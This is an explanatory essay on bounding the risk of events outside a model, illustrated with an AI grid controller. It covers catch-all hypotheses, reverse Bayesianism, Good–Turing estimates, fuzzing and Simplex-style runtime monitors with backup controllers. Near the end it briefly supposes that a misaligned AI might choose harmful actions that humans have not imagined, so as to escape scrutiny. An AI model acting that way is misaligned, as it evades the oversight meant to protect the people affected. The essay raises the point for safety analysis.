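*P*(*H*₁ | *E*) = *P*(*H*₁)*P*(*E* | *H*₁) / [*P*(*H*₁)*P*(*E* | *H*₁) + *P*(*H*₂)*P*(*E* | *H*₂) + *P*(*C*)*P*(*E* | *C*)]

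The last factor, *P*(*E* | *C*), is the problem. The catch-all covers every other theory anyone might ever propose. Some of those theories make the evidence certain and others rule it out, so the catch-all gives the evidence no definite probability. Salmon thought estimating one would mean guessing the future history of science.

Nineteenth-century physicists were in this position when they argued over whether light consists of waves or particles. In 1831 David Brewster, who favoured particles, pointed to dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. Neither theory could explain why a gas would block light of one precise colour but let through colours that were almost the same. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was very strong, since the explanation required a new physics of atoms. But nobody in 1831 could have calculated how strong, because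 nobody knew how likely dark lines would be if both theories were wrong.

Salmon's solution is to compare only the explicit hypotheses. The formula for *H*₂ has the same denominator as the one for *H*₁, so dividing one by the other removes the catch-all:

*P*(*H*₁ | *E*) / *P*(*H*₂ | *E*) = [*P*(*H*₁) / *P*(*H*₂)] × [*P*(*E* | *H*₁) / *P*(*E* | *H*₂)]

This suits scientists, who usually have to choose between the theories they have, but a regulator needs more than a ranking. Suppose the grid developers consider two trip rates equally likely, one storm in 1,000 and one in 200, and the line then trips in two storms running. The probability of that is one in a million at the lower rate and one in 40,000 at the higher, so the evidence favours the higher rate by 25 to 1. If there are no other possibilities, the two rates now have probabilities of about 4% and 96%, and the chance of a trip in the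 next storm is about one in 200. But the ratio is still 25 to 1 if the two rates have probabilities of about 0.04% and 0.96% and the catch-all has the other 99%. The chance of a trip then depends almost entirely on theories that nobody has stated. Salmon accepted this limit and offered the method only for comparing theories.

### Unconceived alternatives

Leaving out the catch-all does little harm if its probability is tiny. *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), by the philosopher Kyle Stanford, gives a reason to think it is large. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of. This is good evidence only if they have thought of the right rivals, and Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to. Charles Darwin, for instance, suggested that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and shape the offspring. According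 to Stanford, it never occurred to Darwin that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, though this fitted the evidence of the time just as well. If the best scientists of the past kept missing such alternatives, today's are probably missing some too.

The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach replied that most scientific work is recent, because science has grown so fast, and that the best theories have been stable over this recent period. Failures from the 1860s would then be a small and unrepresentative part of the record. Stanford has since argued that modern funding and peer review discourage unorthodox theories, so more scientists may not explore a wider range of theories.

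For a safety bound, the more important reply is that a new theory usually agrees with the old one wherever people had tested the old one thoroughly. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to build bridges, even though relativity replaced it. The catch-all could therefore be very probable in fundamental physics without making a blackout any more likely. Conversely, the battery fault requires no new science. Stanford's argument is a good reason for humility about deep theories, but applying it to the grid would require a history of what grid engineers have failed to think of.

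### Open-minded Bayesianism

In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) worked out how a catch-all can make room for a new hypothesis. In their example, an inspector tests a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it doesn't. She tests five dishes and all are positive, which has a probability of one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one. If she started with equal probabilities for these two hypotheses and has no others, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

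But five positives out of five is surprising even for a careless kitchen, and it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive. Standard Bayesian updating gives her no way to add this hypothesis, which in effect had a probability of zero.

Wenmackers and Romeijn include a catch-all in the list of hypotheses from the start and describe two ways of handling it. In the "vocal" version, the inspector uses symbols for the catch-all's prior and likelihood and carries them through every calculation without giving them values. In the "silent" version, she leaves the catch-all out and treats all her probabilities as conditional on the truth being among her explicit hypotheses. They recommend using the silent version until a new hypothesis comes up, then switching to the vocal version for long enough to add it.

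The new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all, a step the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off". Doctors do something similar when they discover a disease, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains was previously part of the hypothesis that some unknown disease causes a patient's symptoms. The inspector chooses the prior she would have given to contaminated strips if she had thought of them before the tests, and then updates on the evidence she already has.

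Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer not to put a number on the catch-all, but their method allows it, and numbers make the steps easier to follow. Suppose the inspector had given 10% to "something else" and now moves 1% of her total probability from there to contaminated strips:

| Hypothesis | Old prior | New prior | Probability of five positives | Result, if one of the first three is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
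| Careful kitchen | 45% | 45% | 1 in 10 billion | Almost 0 |
| Careless kitchen | 45% | 45% | 0.032% | 1.4% |
| Contaminated strips | Not stated | 1% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Something else | 10% | 9% | Unknown | Left out |

She has gone from near certainty that the kitchen is careless to thinking carelessness very unlikely to explain the results, without testing another dish. But the last column is still conditional. The true probability of "something else" after the tests could be anywhere from zero to about 90%, depending on the unknown likelihood.

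Earman worried that shaving off probability from the catch-all for each new hypothesis would eventually use it up. If each hypothesis takes half of what is left, an initial 10% falls below 0.01% after ten discoveries, leaving very little for the next theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this problem by leaving the catch-all's probability unspecified, so it can't be said to have run low. They concede that the problem returns once the catch-all has a definite value, which a calculated risk bound requires.

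People can also invent hypotheses to fit the data. "The first five dishes are infected and every other dish is fine" also gives the results a probability of 100%. If it too gets a prior of 1%, it ends up as probable as contaminated strips. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method, unlike standard Bayesianism, does not guarantee that the agent's predictions will eventually match those of the true hypothesis once it is on the list. The agent can keep adopting new hypotheses that fit the past data but predict badly. The paper fixes this by giving a new hypothesis no credit for old data, so only later data can raise its probability. The inspector would then start contaminated strips at about 1%, despite the five positives. That is a sensible defence against far-fetched hypotheses, but it would be a worrying rule for a safety regulator,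 since the old data may be what revealed the danger.

Like Solomonoff's scheme, the method keeps the set of possible observations fixed. The inspector's catch-all includes every probability distribution over sequences of positive and negative results, but it has no hypothesis about a strip that turns an unexpected colour. Wenmackers and Romeijn say they have not dealt with changes to the observations themselves, which they consider more radical.

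### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists approached the problem by studying choices rather than theories. Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism*, circulated in 2010 and published in 2013, gives the best-known rule. It constructs the possible states of the world from acts and consequences, so that each state specifies what every available act would lead to. If the grid controller can shut down the gas plant at noon or keep it running, and either act can end with the lights on or with a blackout, there are four states.

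Awareness can then grow in several ways. Discovering a new consequence, such as a damaged transformer, raises the number of states from four to nine. Discovering a new act, such as running the plant at half power, raises it from four to eight by splitting each old state in two. People can also discover that an act may have a consequence they had thought impossible for it. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without knowing that this bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever.

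The battery fault is a discovery of this last kind. The original four states include "blackout if the plant shuts down, lights on if it keeps running", although nobody mentioned batteries. Listing acts and consequences therefore covers some events whose causes are unknown. But the developers would have had to give that state enough probability without knowing any way it could happen on a calm day.

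In all these cases, Karni and Vierø's rule is to keep the ratios between old possibilities fixed. If *A* and *B* are two of the old states, *P* is the old probability and *P*⁺ the new one, then

*P*⁺(*A*) / *P*⁺(*B*) = *P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)

When a new act splits the old states, the rule applies to the total probability of each old state's parts. Ordinary Bayesian learning rules out some states and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. This rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it adds new states and scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. Karni and Vierø derive it from axioms about choice. The main axiom is that a discovery should not change anyone's preference between two bets that differ only in the old states.

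If the new states have a total probability of *u*, the rule multiplies every old probability by 1 − *u*, as in the wider distribution *P*ᵤ described earlier, but it doesn't determine *u*. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, and answer that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't explain where its priors come from either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone who needs *u* for a certificate.

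### Counterexamples

Keeping the ratios fixed is not always reasonable. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson give the example of someone who sees their partner going into their best friend's house when the partner was supposed to be working late. An affair now seems more likely than an ordinary warm friendship. Then another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, because it offers an innocent explanation of the evidence. Steele and Stefánsson therefore limit the rule to cases where the new possibility has no bearing on the comparison between the old ones.

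Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no such restriction will work. In Mahtani's example, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with the landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and thinks each of them equally likely to be the singer, so "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" both have a probability of 50%. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be a second tenant. If the ratio of those two probabilities has to stay fixed, the second tenant has no probability of being the singer. Steele and Stefánsson's version avoids this by keeping Bob and the landlord equally likely but letting both probabilities fall, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises above 50%, as it should.

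Now suppose someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The possibilities are related in the same way as before, with heads in place of the landlord and the lion in place of Bob. But a fair coin still lands heads half the time, so only the lion should lose probability. Steele and Stefánsson's rule would lower the probability of heads as well. Because the two cases have the same structure, a rule that depends only on structure can't get both right.

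A safety engineer can run into the same difficulty. Suppose the grid developers believe that only storms trip the line, then learn that construction workers can trip it with a digger. If they got their trip rate by counting every past trip, the total can stay the same, with storms accounting for less of it, as with the coin. If they calculated the rate from wind strength, the diggers add to the total, as with the second tenant. Whether the risk bound should go up depends on how they got the rate, which is not part of the probability distribution.

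One defence of the rule, *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024), separates the change into two stages. We first work out how the old possibilities fit into the new picture, then assign probabilities. On this view, Mahtani's examples show that we lack a theory of the first stage. This seems right, since the developers must first decide whether their trip rate already included diggers.

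In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism and rejects the common view that catch-all propositions are defective. She argues that becoming aware of something means learning to distinguish possibilities one had previously lumped together. On this view, the battery fault was part of "something else" all along. This has the advantage of treating every discovery as a split of an existing possibility, but the developers still need to have given "something else" a suitable probability beforehand.

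General arguments have not settled how beliefs should change when someone learns of a new possibility. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) applies the standard arguments for Bayesian updating to this question. These arguments all support the same rule when someone learns new evidence, but they support different rules for new possibilities, some of which look too strict and others too weak. The inventors of reverse Bayesianism have also loosened it in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020), which allows a discovery to also rule out states that had seemed possible.

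### Expecting to be surprised

The agents in Karni and Vierø's first model always believe that their current list is complete, however many discoveries they have made. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) corrects this by adding a consequence called "none of the above". With two acts and two known consequences, there are now nine states. Four are fully described, and in the other five at least one act leads to something unlisted.

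Karni and Vierø require every bet to be one that people can settle. A bet that something unlisted will happen meets this condition, because afterwards everyone can check the result against the list. The bet also makes the agent's belief measurable. Suppose the developers are indifferent between a ticket that pays £100 if the controller causes an unlisted outcome and a ticket that pays £100 with a known 1% chance. They give unlisted outcomes a probability of 1%. So an agent can rationally assign a probability to what it has not conceived, at least taken as a whole. However, this probability measures the developers' confidence in their list, and they may be badly wrong.

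The probability of an unknown outcome can also differ from one act to another. In the paper's example, a navigator leaving Spain for India may be sure that the familiar route around Africa will end in safe arrival or shipwreck, but think that sailing west might lead to something else. A regulator could similarly demand a larger reserve for a controller that tries new ways of running the grid than for one that repeats old routines. In the theory, the unknown outcome can also have its own value, which is low for someone who fears it and high for someone who finds it exciting.

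After a discovery, the probability of "none of the above" may fall, rise or stay the same. As explorers mapped the Earth, there was less left to find, but the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up many new questions as well as answering old ones. This resolves Earman's worry, since the catch-all can grow again. But Karni and Vierø treat all three responses as permissible and leave the agent to decide which one fits a given discovery.

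In a talk for Stockholm University's *Higher seminar in the philosophy of science*, Stefánsson argued that rationality hardly constrains how people respond to a new possibility, but places surprisingly strict limits on how they can expect to respond. Such a limit would plausibly apply to developers whose last five safety reviews each uncovered a new danger and raised the estimated risk. If they expect the sixth review to do the same, they have no good reason to wait for it before raising the estimate.

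### Spending a reserve

These ideas let the grid developers account for newly discovered risks. Suppose their certified risk is 1 in a million per day, and they reserve a further 1,000 in a million for events outside the model, all of which they count as blackouts. The total is about 1,001 in a million. Then someone thinks of the battery fault, and the developers judge that it would cause a blackout on 10 days in a million. They move that amount from the reserve to the stated risk, which rises to 11 in a million while the reserve falls to 990, so the total is unchanged. Without a reserve, the bound they gave the regulator would have proved too low by a factor of eleven.

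If manufacturers then stagger their updates and remove the danger, the total drops to 991 in a million. The developers could coherently leave it there, on the grounds that they have one less thing to discover, or raise the reserve again, because the batteries made them wonder about car chargers and water heaters.

This method works only if the initial reserve is large enough. If the developers had held back only 5 in a million, they could not have taken 10 in a million from it. They would have had to scale down the probabilities of the ordinary days instead, as reverse Bayesianism allows, and admit that their total of 6 in a million had been too low. They could have followed all of these rules and still started with a reserve that small.

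## Estimating the unseen from what has been seen

An operating log can supply some of the evidence needed for a reserve. Suppose the grid controller has run for 10,000 hours and an engineer has checked the log for each hour. Nearly all the hours were ordinary. The rest each contained an anomaly, such as a frozen sensor or a line that ran hot, and seven kinds of anomaly appeared in only one hour each. The engineer can use those seven to estimate how often new kinds of anomaly will appear, without knowing what they will be.

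### The Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds of event not yet observed. Here it is the chance that the next hour brings a kind of anomaly that isn't in the log. The usual estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations:

7 / 10,000 = 0.0007

At that rate, something new turns up about once every 1,430 hours, or two months. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented the method while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

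We can see why it works by treating each hour in the log as if it came last. Its anomaly would have been new if no other hour contained the same kind, which is true of exactly seven hours. So seven of the 10,000 hours would have brought a new kind of anomaly, and the next hour should have about a 7 in 10,000 chance of doing so.

The algebra is short. Let *p*ₓ be the probability that an hour brings anomaly *x*, and add up over all kinds of anomaly, including those nobody has thought of. Kind *x* stays out of the log for *n* hours with probability (1 − *p*ₓ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass after *n* hours is

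E[*M*ₙ] = Σ *p*ₓ(1 − *p*ₓ)ⁿ

Kind *x* appears exactly once if it occurs in one of the *n* hours and in none of the others, which has probability *n* · *p*ₓ(1 − *p*ₓ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number seen once, E[Φ₁]. Dividing by *n* gives

E[Φ₁] / *n* = Σ *p*ₓ(1 − *p*ₓ)ⁿ⁻¹ = E[*M*ₙ₋₁]

On average, then, the estimate equals the missing mass one hour earlier. The missing mass can only have shrunk since then, so the estimate is slightly too high. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) shows that the average excess is no more than 1/*n* for a version that counts only the kinds of interest, here the anomalies. Lee and Böhme's *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) derives the exact bias and uses a genetic algorithm to find estimators with about 80% of the original estimator's mean squared error.

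The sum includes the battery fault, although nobody had to name it. The estimate comes from the grid's record, not from the model, so it is consistent with the earlier argument that a model's probabilities put no limit on how likely events outside the model are.

### How far to trust it

An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong for one particular log. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, derived a confidence interval for the missing mass. With whatever confidence one asks for, the missing mass is at most

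Φ₁ / *n* + *c* / √*n*

where the constant *c* depends on the confidence level but not on how the probabilities are spread over the kinds. The margin shrinks slowly. Acharya, Bao and colleagues calculated that the mean squared error is about 0.608/*n* in the worst case. For 10,000 hours that is a typical error of 0.008, eleven times the estimate itself. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average, turns this into a 95% margin of about 0.035. The log would then guarantee only that fewer than one hour in 28 brings something new.

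The grid is probably far from the worst case, in which there are a great many equally likely kinds of anomaly, most of them seen once or never. If every kind of anomaly is rare, the number seen once behaves roughly like a Poisson count, and a count of seven is consistent with an average missing mass of 3 to 14 in 10,000. This narrower range depends on that assumption about the grid.

The method also gives little information about probabilities below 1/*n*. An anomaly with a probability of one in a million per hour has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 hours. If no kind had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but new kinds could still appear. More data do not always reduce the relative error, because the missing mass shrinks as well. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that the ratio of the estimate to the true missing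 mass approaches 1 only under assumptions about the distribution.

Seven in 10,000 per hour comes to about 1.7% per day. In the last section, the developers reserved 0.1% per day for events outside the model and counted all of them as blackouts. If they also counted every new anomaly in the log as a blackout, they would need a reserve about 17 times as large. Counting frozen sensors as blackouts would be absurd, but missing mass measures only probability, not severity, so a flickering display counts the same as a city without power.

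The developers could count only severe anomalies, but they would probably have seen none exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. They could instead study how severity varies. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) estimates how likely a software tester is to see a larger discrepancy than any so far. This approach helps when the danger is a larger value of something already measured, like the peak demand of 630 megawatts.

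### Bugs that testing has not found

Software fuzzing is the best place to test such estimates, because one can keep running the fuzzer and compare the estimates with what it finds. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for failures. When it has found none, the residual risk is the probability that the next input triggers a bug.

Nobody can count undiscovered bugs, so Marcel Böhme and others count pieces of code instead. An input that triggers a new bug usually reaches some part of the program for the first time. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out the reasoning as a chain:

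residual risk ≤ probability of reaching new code ≤ expected number of new pieces of code

When applied to code, the Good–Turing formula estimates how many new pieces of code the next run will reach, which can be far higher than the probability that the run reaches any new code. In one example, four pieces of code have been reached exactly once after 99 runs, so the estimate is 4/99, or about 0.04. The hundredth run then enters a long, rarely used branch and reaches more than a thousand new pieces. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is not a useful upper bound on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1.

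They fix this by counting runs instead of pieces. Only three of the 100 runs reached anything that no other run did, so the new estimate is 0.03. They tested the new estimator on eight widely used programs by fuzzing each for 24 hours, then for another 24 to see what the first day missed. Its median error was about a fifth of the older estimator's. For the database SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell below one in a thousand after about six minutes. The new estimate fell below that level after seven minutes, and the old one after nearly six hours.

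Both estimates were much further off for actual bugs. In four programs with known bugs, the new estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times the true residual risk, and the old one was about 125 to 3,600 times. They were too high because most new code contains no bug, just as most new anomalies cause no blackout. The error is at least on the safe side, and Lee and Böhme, who presented the work at a software engineering conference in April 2026, describe the new estimate as an upper limit.

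The error can go the other way when the fuzzer adapts as it runs. Greybox fuzzers, now the common kind, keep any input that reaches new code and make variations on it, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk in this case, so an engineer who trusted them might stop far too early. They proposed corrections, but in Lee and Böhme's later tests, one of these, which uses only the data since the fuzzer last saved a new input, gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 for every program.

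### When nothing has happened at all

Sometimes the developers care about one event that has never occurred, such as a blackout. If its probability is *p* per hour, *n* hours pass without it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of so clean a record satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 hours without a blackout, the developers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 per hour. That covers blackouts from every cause operating during those hours, including causes missing from the world model.

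The 3/*n* rule applies to an event chosen in advance. A limit that holds for every unseen kind at once has to be higher. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, gives the example of young Māori women in New Zealand, who had 58 new cases of cancer in one year, covering 37 of the study's 75 types. The other 38 types were still possible. The simplest correction replaces 3/*n* with ln(*k*/0.05)/*n*, where *k* is the number of types. Painsky derived a limit that doesn't require knowing *k*. For 10,000 hours, it is about 10 in 10,000 for each unseen kind, though many unseen kinds could still add up to much more.

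Peter Walley took another approach in 1996, with what he called the imprecise Dirichlet model. A Bayesian learning about categories often starts with a Dirichlet prior, which acts like *s* imaginary observations shared out among them. If category *j* gets a share *t*ⱼ and has turned up *n*ⱼ times in *N* real observations, the probability that it comes next is

(*n*ⱼ + *s* · *t*ⱼ) / (*N* + *s*)

Walley allowed every possible split of the shares instead of choosing one. An unseen category has *n*ⱼ = 0, so its probability ranges from 0 to *s*/(*N* + *s*). Walley suggested an *s* of 1 or 2. With *s* = 2 and *N* = 10,000, the upper probability that the next hour brings something new is 2/10,002.

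Walley's formula has the advantage of giving the same answer however finely the categories are divided, which suits someone drawing marbles from a bag without knowing what colours it holds. But it makes no use of the seven kinds of anomaly seen only once. If each of the 10,000 hours had brought a different anomaly, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of another new one would be 1, and Walley's upper probability would still be 2 in 10,000. His upper probability is also lower than the Good–Turing estimate for the actual log. It is an upper limit over one family of priors, so the true probability can exceed it.

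The choice of prior matters even more for Laplace's rule of succession, the oldest rule of this kind. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes an alternative from 1932, in which Haldane gave some prior probability to the hypothesis that the event never happens. If that prior probability is a half, the probability of a first occurrence on the next trial falls to 1/(*n* + 2)².

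| Method, after 10,000 hours | What the figure refers to | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing, seven kinds seen once | Anything new in the next hour | 7 in 10,000 |
| Walley's model, *s* = 2 | Anything new in the next hour | Up to 2 in 10,000 |
| Rule of three | One chosen event that has not occurred | Below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence |
| Painsky | Each unseen kind, all at once | Below about 10 in 10,000, with 95% confidence |
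| Laplace | One chosen event in the next hour | 1 in 10,000 |
| Haldane | One chosen event in the next hour | 1 in 100 million |

Haldane's figure is 10,000 times lower than Laplace's on the same evidence. A developer can get a very small number from a short log only by assuming beforehand that the event may well be impossible.

### Three billion hours

Regulators have long asked for a failure rate of about one in a billion per hour for the most critical systems in airliners. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even demonstrating the grid regulator's rate of one in a million per day would take more than 8,000 years.

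Two papers from 1993 established this limit for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA also considered the obvious ways around it. One is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will rarely fail together. But showing that the failures are independent at such low rates would take an impossible amount of testing.

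Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If one starts with no strong opinion about a system's reliability and it runs for some time without failing, one can give it only about an even chance of running as long again. Laplace's rule gives the same answer. One can be much more confident after a short test only if one already believed strongly that the system was reliable.

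The developers could run a thousand controllers at once, which would cut 340,000 years to 340, but grids with the same brand of battery can all black out on the same afternoon, so their hours are not independent evidence. The developers could also simulate billions of hours, but the simulator contains a world model, and if that model has no batteries, the simulated hours provide no evidence about them.

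Testing can therefore support a reserve of perhaps one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, but no test of practical length can support one in a billion. Testing can still provide good evidence that a tiny reserve is too small, as when many kinds of anomaly appear only once in the log.

### What the log has to be like

All these methods assume that future hours resemble past ones. If the number of home batteries doubles or the developers update the controller, the old hours become weaker evidence. The tests must also resemble real use. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a software component that two document viewers include by default, on millions of computers. OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs, did not cover it, so even a flawless record for other components would have been no evidence about this one.

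Hours can also depend on each other. If a new kind of fault lasts three hours, the engineer logs it three times, so it never counts as a fault seen once and the estimate is too low. Counting each episode as one observation avoids this.

People must also recognise a new event as new, which is harder. The corroded joint was logged as "line holds" for months. Even for visible anomalies, the estimate depends on how the engineer sorts them. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 hours contain an anomaly. If the engineer describes each one down to the part's serial number, all 40 are unique and the estimate is 40 in 10,000. If the engineer logs them all as "equipment fault", no kind appears exactly once and the estimate is zero.

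*Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) estimates the chance that the next observation will be similar, not necessarily identical, to one seen exactly once, or exactly *k* times. Researchers can use any definition of similarity, as long as they fix it before looking at the data. The worst-case error is of the same order as for exact matches. But the theorem covers events that resemble past ones, so it does not cover the battery fault, which resembles no past event.

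Finally, the methods assume that nothing is searching for gaps. An attacker, or a controller that keeps looking for plans that score better on its objective, can make the estimate of what remains unseen too low, just as a greybox fuzzer can.

### Hazards that nobody has observed

A log contains little evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened, so *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes imagining catastrophes systematically rather than waiting to observe them. It divides possible events into those that have been observed, those that have been imagined and those that "God alone knows". Imagining an event moves it from the third group to the second.

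Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an exercise that the US Treasury already sets for insurers. In a recent one, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest. The proposal would repeat this kind of exercise for advanced AI. In each round, one group would write a detailed story of a disaster, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, would estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost. An agency would then add the result to a running total and commission the next story.

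The best part of the proposal is that it separates writing a disaster scenario from judging how likely it is. People who invent a vivid disaster tend to believe in it, and an underwriter who didn't write it is freer to call it nearly impossible. Detail also helps, because when a scenario has a definite sequence of steps, readers can see where someone could have interrupted it.

For each imagined scenario *k*, let *λ*ₖ be the underwriters' estimate of its frequency and *ξ*ₖ their estimate of the average loss. The scenario adds *λ*ₖ · *ξ*ₖ to the expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues compare this total with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history and would have taken scenario *k* into account anyway with probability *π*ₖ. The difference is

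Σ (*π*ₖ − 1) · *λ*ₖ · *ξ*ₖ

which is negative unless the analyst would have thought of everything. Suppose the battery fault would black out the city on 10 days in a million, at a cost of £500 million. That is an expected loss of £5,000 a day. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it would be too low by £4,000 a day on average.

This is true almost by definition. The formula compares the analyst with the underwriters, not with the actual risk, so it shows an improvement only if the underwriters are roughly right. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but they assume the errors average out to zero, and no catastrophe has occurred to check the estimates against. They also discuss overly anxious panels that overstate a disaster. They present a design and a model but report no trial of either.

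Carpenter and colleagues don't assign a number to what remains unimagined. They treat it as given from outside the model and leave it out of the comparison because both analysts miss it. They warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about the rest. Scenario writers may also share blind spots or keep producing variations on familiar disasters. A misaligned AI system might prefer harmful actions that humans haven't imagined, since nobody would be watching for them. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret from such systems, though this would make it harder for the people involved to share what they know.

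### Overlap between lists of hazards

If several teams list hazards separately, the overlap between their lists might show how many hazards they all missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see what fraction of the next catch has marks.

Suppose one team lists 40 hazards to the grid, another lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it finds half of all hazards, its 30 must be half of a total of 60. In general, for lists of length *a* and *b* with *m* entries in common, the estimated total is

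*a* · *b* / *m*

Together the two teams have found 50 different hazards, so they have missed about 10.

The formula assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, some hazards are obvious and others obscure. Suppose there are 100 hazards, half of them obvious and half obscure, and each team has an 80% chance of listing each obvious one and a 10% chance of listing each obscure one. On average, each list has 45 entries, with 32 or 33 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 62. The teams have found 57 or 58 hazards between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about five, when they had actually missed more than 40.

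Software engineers have tried the method on code reviews, where reviewers search the same document for defects. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), Lionel Briand and colleagues found that with too few reviewers, no version of the method was accurate enough and it could substantially underestimate the number of defects. The method can also overestimate when teams have different specialities. If one team lists only electrical faults and the other only cyberattacks, the lists hardly overlap and the estimated total is enormous.

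Comparing two teams' lists is therefore better for revealing gaps than for ruling them out. If teams with similar backgrounds produce lists with little in common, they have almost certainly missed a great deal. A close match may mean that they found nearly everything, but it may also mean that their similar training led them to miss the same things.

Even a perfect count of missing hazards would not be a probability. Ten missed hazards might each occur once a year or once in a million years, and the lists contain no evidence about which. A deeper problem is that the lists sample what people think of, whereas the operating log samples what the grid does. The log's missing mass is therefore about the grid, but the overlap between lists at best predicts what the next team would add. If no power engineer would ever think of a battery manufacturer's update schedule, collecting a hundred more lists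 from power engineers would increase the overlap and push the estimated number of missing hazards towards zero, even though none of the lists included the battery fault.

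## Detecting that the model no longer fits, and switching to a fallback

Even if no engineer lists the battery fault, it will change the grid's readings when it happens. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether observations still fit the model. When they stop fitting, the system can hand control to a simpler, more cautious controller. This can work without anyone foreseeing the fault, but only if the fault shows up in the readings early enough and the cautious controller can handle it.

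### Main controller, monitor and backup

Both of ARIA's theses combine monitoring with a fallback. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple asked for a backup policy to take over whenever the system could not verify that the high-performance policy was safe. The backup would perform less well but stay safe in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple also wanted monitors to track the sensor readings and estimates that the safety proof relies on. Ammann's 2026 thesis describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for how they behave together.

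The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains it with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but not add, remove or change any. If its result is out of order or arrives late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

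Commands to a physical system are harder to check, because often nobody can tell in advance whether a command is right. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would produce. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the limits where the secondary one can keep it stable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup can do much less than the main controller. On the grid, the backup might run the gas plant all day and hold 250 megawatts in reserve.

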